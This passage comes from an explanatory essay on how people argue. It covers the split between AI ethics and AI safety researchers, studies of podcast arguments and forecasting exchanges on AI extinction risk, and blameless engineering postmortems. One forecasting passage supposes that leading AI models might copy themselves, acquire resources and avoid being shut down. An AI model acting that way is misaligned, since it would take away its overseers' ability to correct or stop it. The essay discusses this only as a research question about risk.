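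Adam Gaffney, a critical care physician whom Cara interviewed, called the plan "yet another love letter to medical pseudoscience and conspiracism". He may be right about the claims of chronic infection, but his criticism also covers the research money, which could pay for studies that would show what is wrong with these patients. With Kennedy's name on the plan, people may also start to judge claims about Lyme by what they think of him. Government backing has given one side more standing, but it isn't evidence that long treatment works.

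### "Ethics" and "safety" after the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who worked on AI's risks objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing.

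Accusations of self-interest started almost at once. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, was reportedly about to start an AI company. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* reported that spring that some people suspected he wanted a pause so he could catch up. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft hadn't signed.

Bristow and colleagues describe the division as people usually see it, in order to argue against it. In the stereotype, "ethics" researchers care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and see AI's problems as social. "Safety" or "alignment" researchers care about human extinction and see the problem as technical. Each group has a long list of complaints about the other:

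| | Complaints about safety researchers | Complaints about ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | They put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. | They dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. |
| **Motives** | They worry about extinction because elites are safe from AI's other harms. | They are really arguing about status. |
| **Manner** | They belittle present harms as "pet issues". | They use ridicule, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect". |
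| **Priorities** | They divert money and regulators from people whom AI is hurting now. | They are rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. |

Some of the complaints are technical disagreements about evidence, and others are claims about the other side's motives. Some charges are harsher than those in the table, including the charge that all concern about alignment is rooted in eugenics. Members of both groups also report being punished professionally for raising their concerns. Each group may well be the weaker side in some institutions.

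Bristow and colleagues think one root difference is over how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if the technology keeps improving, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of the other disputes follow from this one, including who is acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see a colleague who spends a career on it as confused or self-interested. In this way, an argument about a forecast can turn into an argument about character even if nobody started out hostile.

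The groups also tend to have different values, so more evidence wouldn't settle everything. Safety researchers mostly aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry most of the burden. Still, Bristow and colleagues find a good deal of common ground. Both groups think technology companies don't take these responsibilities seriously enough, want robust regulation, and worry that mistakes in today's designs will be hard to reverse.

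Bristow and colleagues object to the idea of two camps mainly because it fits so few of the questions people disagree about. Someone can doubt that recent systems are a major advance and still think AI companies hold too much power, or fear extinction and also oppose secrecy about how models work. Open-source developers, security specialists, regulators and people in poorer countries often fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues give many examples of such positions but didn't count how many researchers hold them, so they show that the two-camp picture is incomplete but not how badly it fails.

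They also withheld some of their references, including the source for "pet issues", to protect individuals. That seems considerate in a field this tense, but as with Susan Fiske's column, readers can't look up the remark and judge whether the complaint is fair.

### How far apart the two literatures are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. A paper that matched only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", counted as pure safety. About 45 per cent of the papers were pure safety, 46 per cent pure ethics and just under 10 per cent mixed.

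They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Overall, 83.1 per cent of the links stayed within one field, compared with 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts once in the total but against each field separately. The three figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 joining one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 of every 100 links would have stayed within one field.

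So 83 is well above chance, but part of the excess comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the papers they had written, including joint ones. When two people write a fairness paper together, it links them and also makes both more likely to be labelled "ethics", so co-authors will tend to have matching labels even if neither cares which field the other belongs to. Also, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51 per cent, had work that matched keywords from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps.

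Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. They found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this dependence must therefore be a feature of the whole network, and would probably show up between any two groups in it.

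Their most convincing result is more modest. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent in the shuffled networks. The gap is real, but it doesn't show hostility. Heart surgeons and psychiatrists also seldom write papers together, and they mostly get along. To learn whether distrust keeps safety and ethics researchers apart, someone would have to compare them with two neighbouring specialities that have no quarrel. The conference data also leave out journals, company reports and influential preprints, where the two groups may work together more or less often.

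### Doomers and accelerationists in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, journalists were dividing the field differently. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide published by eNCA, sorted people into "doomers", who warn about AI, accelerationists, who want to build it faster, and a cautious middle made up mostly of large companies. The guide leaves out the ethics researchers of 2023, although the essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had included people alarmed by the practical problems of chatbots and deepfakes. Those problems remain, so someone who learned about the dispute from the newer labels would miss a large part of it.

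The labels also put very different people together, so knowing that somebody is a "doomer" tells you little about what that person wants done. AFP's doomers include Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems in the world. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity, and he wrote in 2023 that the dangers might require destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike.

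AFP reports that accelerationists describe their opponents as a well-financed doomsday "cult" and a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Critics also call Amodei a hypocrite for building what he warns about. Prospect reports that in a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known accelerationists, accused people who fear the pace of AI of a "nihilistic wish" for, among other things, "more suffering and death".

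The safety side makes its own charge about money. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, studied Twitter posts after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, publicly resigned on 8 September in a thread with about 173 million views. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, and sorted the criticism of safety advocates into nine types, such as calling effective altruism, a charity movement that funds work on AI risk, a "doomer cult". All nine types rose sharply after the resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House.

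This is better than an unsupported accusation, because readers can argue about the accounts and the links. But Johnston searched for people spreading these attacks, and not for people praising safety advocates, whose organisations he concedes are also well funded. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype. The posts are good evidence that people with a financial stake helped spread the backlash. They don't show that anybody coordinated it, and they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

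### The premises behind 1,943 conclusions

Accusations of this kind leave out the reasons people give for their views. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied those reasons in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series popular with AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects and broke the argument for each into five kinds of premise. Most of the examples below come from Yann LeCun, a prize-winning computer scientist who thinks fears of catastrophe are overblown, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently.

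| Premise | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | LeCun: throughout history, people have found countermeasures to new technologies. |
| Forecast | Something will happen | LeCun: superintelligence will emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems. |
| Causal | One thing leads to or prevents another | LeCun: if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. |
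| Definitional | What a term means or covers | Yampolskiy: controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual safety machine. |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Andrew Huberman, on AI companions: real human interaction is preferable. |

LeCun and Yampolskiy have no evaluative disagreement here, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues found seven points on which the two men's arguments clashed, and classed three as roots, which don't depend on any of the others. One is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is a causal question about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is a factual question about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance. The other four points all depend on the forecast,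 including whether AI is more like a jet engine that engineers refine over decades or a perpetual motion machine.

The researchers did this for every pair of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from different speakers. At each step, two language models did the reading independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The next table compares the kinds of premise people used with the kinds at the root of their disagreements.

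| | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists talked about facts more than anything else, but they disagreed mostly about what would happen and what would cause it, and seldom about the facts themselves. The debate about jobs was similar, and almost half of its root disagreements were about forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, as people disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship, but the sample was too small to be sure.

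Bristow and colleagues give values a larger role, but the two papers don't necessarily conflict, because they mostly concern different arguments. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher often disagree about whose problems should come first, which a forecast can't fully answer.

In this respect LeCun and Yampolskiy are more like McAlister and Adams than like Jill and Ian. They could trust each other's data completely and still disagree about what will happen in the next ten years.

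### Are the two sides talking past each other?

The quarrel over existential risk is not just a misunderstanding, even though camp labels misdescribe people this badly. Koçak and colleagues examined 9,182 pairs of opposed conclusions on the subject and found that in 82.0 per cent of them, one person could not hold both. The figure was 36.9 per cent for jobs and 25.7 per cent for companionship. A mediator who told optimists and pessimists that their views were compatible would therefore usually be wrong about extinction, but often right about AI companions.

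The 82 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Yampolskiy concludes that control is "effectively unsolvable in the long run" and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models classified this pair as contradictory, but a person could accept a good part of both conclusions. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet airlines manage the risk quite well. The pairs also come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so misreading a single conclusion could affect around a hundred pairs.

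People checked only part of the process. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models. They did not check the later steps, in which the models identified which conclusions clashed and why. The models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated, including 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises. The finding that values play a small part in the dispute over extinction therefore rests partly on the models' inferences about what people had in mind. Koçak and colleagues answer that a months-long exchange between opposing forecasters, which gave them ample opportunity to bring up unstated values, led to the same diagnosis.

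One podcast is also a narrow sample. Its host chooses the guests, and people who accept a three-hour interview may be more willing to explain themselves than people fighting on Twitter. The recordings end in March 2026, six months before the quarrel that AFP and Johnston describe. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity. The attacks that autumn are the sort of thing they fear, but they didn't measure any such change.

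Most importantly for the accusations, the analysis covered only the reasons people stated. A guest with shares in an AI company could give a coherent argument about gradual progress that he wouldn't have found convincing without the shares, and his premises wouldn't reveal that influence.

### Checking a charge about interests

Some of these charges include factual claims that anyone can investigate. In the Lyme dispute, people could find out who paid for a trial, whether an insurer pays its authors, and how much of a clinic's income comes from long treatments. In the AI dispute, AFP reports that Andreessen and his allies lavishly fund political committees, and that Anthropic is leading an effort to match their spending. People can correct statements like these if they are wrong, but they can't look up whether an opponent secretly wants more suffering.

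Bristow and colleagues describe how talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright or surveillance. It can do this even if everyone involved is sincere, and whether or not the danger is real. Some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge this as a condition of working together, which a safety researcher could do without changing any forecasts.

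How much a person's interests should count depends on what other evidence there is. The PLEASE researchers assigned treatments at random and included a placebo group, which left them less room to produce the answer a sponsor might have wanted. A critic who suspects them can examine the protocol. When LeCun predicts gradual progress or Amodei warns of danger, there is much less to examine and more depends on the speaker's judgement, so it's reasonable to ask what each of them stands to gain. Knowing that would not settle how fast AI will improve, and much of LeCun's disagreement with Yampolskiy depends on that forecast.

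## What remains when opponents argue civilly

If insults and accusations are what keep people divided on AI risk, weeks of polite discussion should bring opponents closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study or exchange that opponents design together to find or test what divides them. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

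The institute had already run a larger contest in 2022 between specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records at predicting events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. Critics replied that many of the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. The 2023 exchange was partly a test of that explanation.

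### Eight weeks of discussion

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people, wanting collaborative participants on both sides. Eleven were sceptics from the earlier contest who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent and had explained their reasoning well; nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Many came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

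For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and in paired video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in a few times when a discussion turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics also got a thorough introduction to the other side's case, because they read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from organisations such as DeepMind.

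All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Even that five-point fall may not have been due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would have heard the news without the project.

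Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap either. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. But one reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. The civility also had limits, since four of the 22 participants were dissatisfied with the opposing group.

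Participants in the exchange still wrote about two camps, the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team". One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, objected that he too was concerned about the risk. The project therefore tests what happens when opponents drop most of the heated rhetoric, but it can't show what would have happened without the labels.

### How much a crux is worth

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned 33 of the best into questions for quick forecasts. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

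A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. An event that would terrify everyone is a poor crux if nobody thinks it could happen. The researchers therefore averaged how much each answer would change a forecast, weighting each answer by its likelihood.

Their best question for narrowing the gap was whether, by the end of 2030, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yael, a concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent and the chance of such a finding at 31.5 per cent. Yael's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 30.5 per cent if there were such a finding and fall to 19.4 per cent if there were not.

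The uncertainty in a forecast *p* can be written as:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

*H* is zero when somebody is certain and highest at 50 per cent. With logarithms to base 10, Yael's uncertainty starts at 0.2337. It would be 0.2671 after a "yes" and 0.2137 after a "no", so the expected uncertainty once the answer is known is:

0.315 × 0.2671 + 0.685 × 0.2137 = 0.2305

The question is worth the difference, 0.0032, or about 1.4 per cent of Yael's uncertainty about the catastrophe. Finding out for certain whether it would happen would be worth the full 0.2337.

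The researchers compared Yael with Blake, who started at 0.20 per cent, to see whether the answer would bring their views closer. Blake would go to 0.22 per cent after a "yes" and 0.196 per cent after a "no". The gap between them, now 22.7 points, would widen to about 30.3 points after a "yes" or narrow to 19.2 after a "no". Their combined estimate of the chance of a "yes" is 22 per cent, which makes the expected gap 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35 per cent. By either method, the best crux they found would remove about one point of a 23-point disagreement.

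Most of that reduction would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if 2030 arrived without such a finding. A finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but that sceptic saw only a 1 per cent chance of there being one.

Some of this is arithmetic. A sceptic who gives a claim a 0.1 per cent probability can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. Anyone so confident will expect the answers to most questions to change their estimate very little, however open-minded they are.

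The wording of a crux matters too, because two people could agree on this question as their crux today and still quarrel in 2030 over whether the answer was "yes". One sceptic pointed out that a model might meet all three conditions "only barely", and a reader of the institute's summary thought one condition was much harder to meet than the others.

### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 per cent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The sceptics' question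 was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5 per cent.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely didn't trust each other's analyses. This resembles the distrust between Jill and Ian in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, except that here it persisted through two months of mostly courteous conversation. But one sceptic, Gus, added that his response would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. He was declining to defer to them, not refusing to look at their evidence.

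### What the two groups disagreed about

The researchers considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the first, that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other. The second was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Their expectations did differ on many questions, but no single question accounted for more than about 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might matter more.

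The third explanation, different expectations about the long term, had much more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median probability was 88 per cent among the concerned and 90 per cent among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

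The researchers also asked about a wider set of disasters caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The table gives the median chance of at least one of them in each period. The columns may not add up to 100 per cent because each figure is a separate median.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
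| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such disaster by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' forecasts over a thousand years look surprisingly similar, at 40 and 30 per cent, partly because they include disasters much milder than extinction. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 3000. The groups' median forecasts that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 were still 12 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

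The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The evidence for this comes mostly from the participants' comments. A reply to the institute's summary offers a simpler account, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory because precedent doesn't support the prediction. If so, the concerned group might trust long arguments no more than anyone else does on subjects other than AI. The institute lists this as an open question.

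The exchange points to the same kind of disagreement that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews. The researchers later published the exchange in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### When opponents can run an experiment

AI risk may be an unusually hard case because nobody can run an experiment on the year 2100. Psychologists have tried the same method on a question they could test, whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Some psychologists think they do, some think both sides are equally rigid, and others think people at both extremes are the most rigid.

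*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and dropped any that even one of them thought flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. A moderator who had no published stake in the dispute analysed the data.

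Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of each statement, and rated it again. For example, some rated the statement that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, while others rated a matching statement that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less.

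The opponents agreed on the size and direction of these effects but not on what they meant, because a difference of two or three points can count as support for the first view or as close enough to zero to support the second. They had deliberately chosen not to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Setting a threshold might have produced a winner, but they could well have spent months arguing about it.

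They did replace a dispute about which side is closed-minded with a shared estimate that the difference is tiny, at least on this measure. They now suggest studying which situations make people rigid. But to agree on this measure they discarded 43 others, and the result is not direct evidence about those. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, describes a related problem. When every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, researchers may settle on a test that is peripheral to the theories.

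People sometimes change their minds in adversarial collaborations. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of these projects. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. One participant said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". One team did change its mind, after finding that a choice in its own analysis had helped produce the conflict with the existing model. Conflicts during the projects were mostly minor, but the work was harder than an ordinary project.

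Language models might take over some of the work of running an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them to organise information, structure the debate and propose experiments in a dispute over "minority salience", people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display (*AI Assists Adversarial Collaboration in Debate on Minority Salience*). This could make such projects easier to start, but the opponents still have to accept a test as fair.

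### Newcomers moved more than experts

Civil discussion can shift beliefs quickly when the listeners are new to the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour.

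In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but this is too few to show a trend.

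The most likely reason is that the experts had heard the arguments before. That would also help explain why the forecasters in 2023 hardly changed their views, since many of them had already taken part in the earlier contest. But a change of view doesn't necessarily show learning. The audience had chosen to attend and heard only one advocate, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its authors.

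### What a quiet room leaves out

These exchanges suggest that civil argument can show where beliefs diverge, and what evidence might settle part of the dispute, even when it barely changes those beliefs. Before 2023, a concerned researcher could suppose that the sceptics hadn't read the arguments. Now both groups have made numerical forecasts on dozens of questions, most of which will have answers by 2030. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told 80,000 Hours that the earlier contest was meant to show people's starting beliefs, and that both groups might be wrong.

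Heated argument may still do harm. The organisers picked collaborative people, paid them by the hour and supplied moderators, and there was no comparison group without those advantages. A hostile exchange might have widened the gap between the groups, in which case keeping it the same was an achievement. Isch and colleagues have a similar problem, because none of their survey respondents had started a collaboration and failed to finish it. People who can't stand to work with their opponents are missing from this research, much as developers who gave up on Linux are missing from its mailing list.

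These private exchanges also lacked the audience that a public quarrel has. Specialists who have known each other's arguments for years may learn little from another round, polite or rude. The people watching may be hearing the arguments for the first time, and at Harvard their views changed most. If heated rhetoric affects beliefs about a technical question, it may do so mainly by changing what newcomers hear and whom they trust, which a study of 22 well-informed volunteers couldn't detect.

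## How a blameless postmortem is carried out

A blameless postmortem is a procedure for getting an engineer whose change has just broken a shop's checkout page to tell the rest of the company what she knows. She might lose her bonus or her job by speaking up, whereas the volunteers who argued about AI risk in 2023 lost little by explaining how they had reached their forecasts. Software engineers borrowed most of the procedure from people who study plane crashes and hospital deaths.

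### From aviation to online shops

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in *A new Just Culture algorithm*, dates the basic idea to the 1940s, when engineers and psychologists who studied how people use machines began to ask what was responsible for an error instead of who. They found that people's actions depended on features of their tools and tasks, which designers could change.

Aviation also needed people to report mistakes that nobody else had seen. An air traffic controller who nearly causes a collision may be the only person who knows how it happened, and reporting it can amount to a confession. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, describes a European directive from 2003 that forbids states from taking legal action against people who send in incident reports, except in cases of gross negligence. He also cites a 50 per cent drop in incident reports after the authorities prosecuted air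 traffic controllers over a near miss.

The psychologist James Reason supplied much of the theory. In his "Swiss cheese" model, an organisation has several layers of defence, such as training, checklists and alarms, and every layer has holes. An accident happens when the holes line up, so the person who made the last mistake is only part of the explanation. Doctors working on patient safety adopted Reason's ideas early. In *Personal accountability in healthcare*, the physician Robert Wachter (2012) thinks they did so partly because the ideas were largely correct and partly because American doctors, who feared lawsuits, wouldn't have cooperated otherwise.

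John Allspaw brought this thinking to software in his 2012 essay for Etsy. He drew on Dekker's contrast between the "Bad Apple Theory", that a company becomes safer by removing careless people, and a newer view, that an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system. Google cited the essay in its first reliability handbook, published in 2016, and followed the handbook with a workbook of practical examples in 2018. By then Etsy had built a course for the people who lead its reviews. Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016), in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*, report that more non-engineers than engineers had taken it.

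### How punishment could cause more failures

On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw presents his case against punishment as a cycle. It would go like this if Tomas's configuration change had caused the outage:

1. Tomas rolls out the change and the checkout page fails.
2. His managers punish him, shame him or send him for retraining.
3. Engineers trust managers less, because they expect them to look for a scapegoat.
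4. The engineers stop volunteering details and start working in ways that protect them from criticism.
5. Managers lose track of how people really do the work, and engineers don't hear about hazards that their colleagues have noticed.
6. The hazards stay in place, so errors become more likely.
7. Somebody else causes an outage, and the cycle starts again.

The fifth step is the least obvious. Engineers might routinely skip a slow test before small changes because it often fails for no reason. Managers who believe everyone runs the test will think their operation is safer than it is. An engineer might mention the skipped test while describing an ordinary afternoon, but probably not if doing so could hurt their chances of promotion.

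Dekker argues that threats don't stop people from making errors, only from reporting them. Many people disagree and believe that fear makes workers careful. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire after mechanics had loaded oxygen generators into its hold, and 110 people died. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported the prosecution that followed because people needed "some fear" of what might happen if they did their jobs badly. Dekker's argument is convincing for slips, such as picking up the wrong bag of medicine, because nobody decides to make them. It's less convincing for deliberate choices, such as skipping a test, because the fear of getting caught could change what people choose.

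Allspaw argues from experience and safety research, and doesn't measure the steps. Hospitals do seem to have had the kind of silence he describes. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, David Marx (2001) reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor, told the US Congress that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Leape blamed punishment, but long forms and busy staff would also keep the figure low.

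### Why "should have" explains so little

People at a review already know how the incident ended, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was. An engineer may have had forty graphs in front of him at 14:02 and no reason to watch one more closely than the rest. By 15:00, everyone knows which graph mattered and finds it hard to believe he missed it.

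The usual result is a statement such as "Tomas should have tested the new setting with slow replies." Allspaw and colleagues point out that this describes something that never happened. An investigator picks one of the many things Tomas didn't do, treats it as the cause, and recommends that people do what they should next time. The statement may be true, but it doesn't explain why a competent engineer skipped the test, so another may skip it next month.

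Safety researchers look for that explanation with a principle called local rationality, which holds that an act made sense to the person given what he knew, wanted and was paying attention to at the time. Dekker compares this to seeing the events from inside a tunnel, without knowing what is at the far end. A reviewer who takes this view might learn that nobody could run a test with slow replies because the test copy of the shop always replies instantly, which is a fixable problem. In his essay, Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who thinks people have accidents because they believe that the bad outcome can't happen, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that their goal is well worth the risk. Hollnagel rejects the idea that people have accidents because they gamble and lose.

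The order in which a group recounts an incident also affects what it notices. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that sells alerting software, recommends starting the timeline before the incident and working forward. If Ines and Tomas worked backward from the failure, they would tend to notice only the events that led to it. Working forward, they would also find the three false alarms earlier that afternoon, which might explain why Tomas ignored a fourth alarm.

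Google gives an example of how to deal with hindsight during a meeting. A vice-president says that someone must have known the plan was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer suggests asking instead whether there were any warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. That question leaves open whether somebody gave a warning, without implying that the warning was as clear then as it is now.

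People who run these reviews differ in how much they assume about their colleagues. Allspaw assumes only that an action made sense to the person who took it, since they wouldn't have taken it otherwise. That is true of nearly everything people do on purpose, even when drunk, so it's a good reason to keep asking questions but isn't evidence of whether they behaved well. Google goes further and assumes good intentions. In *Beyond Blameless*, the blogger Senior Oops Engineer quotes a similar statement that facilitators can use to open a meeting, saying roughly that everyone did their best with the skills and resources available.

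An engineer who knew about the test and didn't bother to run it didn't do his best. A facilitator can use Allspaw's weaker assumption, which doesn't require anyone to believe something doubtful about a colleague.

### The steps of a review

At Google, teams decide in advance what will trigger a postmortem. The usual triggers include any loss of data, an outage or recovery that lasts longer than a set time, a problem that an on-call engineer had to fix, and a failure that the monitoring system missed. Anyone with a stake in the incident can also ask for a postmortem. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes a looser rule, which is to review significant incidents whose outcome surprised people. A fixed list helps when people are already tense, because nobody has to accuse anyone to start a review. For example, if forty minutes of failed checkouts always leads to a review, the payments team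 can hold one without seeming to blame another team.

The next step is to choose a facilitator for the meeting. Allspaw and colleagues want someone who had no part in the incident, along with a separate note-taker. The people closest to the events draft a timeline from logs, graphs, chat messages and the recorded times of each action. The facilitator reads it and then talks privately to the people their colleagues would normally blame, since they tend to know the most and be the most worried. Everyone in the timeline is invited, and ideally every team mentioned in it sends at least one person.

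In a one-hour meeting, the group spends 35 to 40 minutes going through the timeline and adding what each person saw, expected and considered. The facilitator asks people to write down ideas for fixes and save them for later, because early ideas often turn out to be pointless once the group knows more of the story. The table paraphrases some of the questions that Allspaw and colleagues suggest.

| When a participant says | The facilitator might ask |
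|---|---|
| "It was broken." | How could you tell? When did you first notice? |
| "I decided to page the person on call." | What led you to that decision? Have you ever decided not to in a similar situation? |
| "I paged the database team after twenty minutes." | What made you do it then? How did you know it was the right team? |
| "Obviously I didn't want to do it that way." | Is that obvious to everyone here? |

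Allspaw and colleagues prefer "how" questions to "why" questions, because people asked why they did something tend to defend themselves. The last question in the table seems particularly useful when two teams attend. If Tomas says that shorter waiting times are obviously safe and half the room disagrees, the group has found a difference in belief that existed before the failure.

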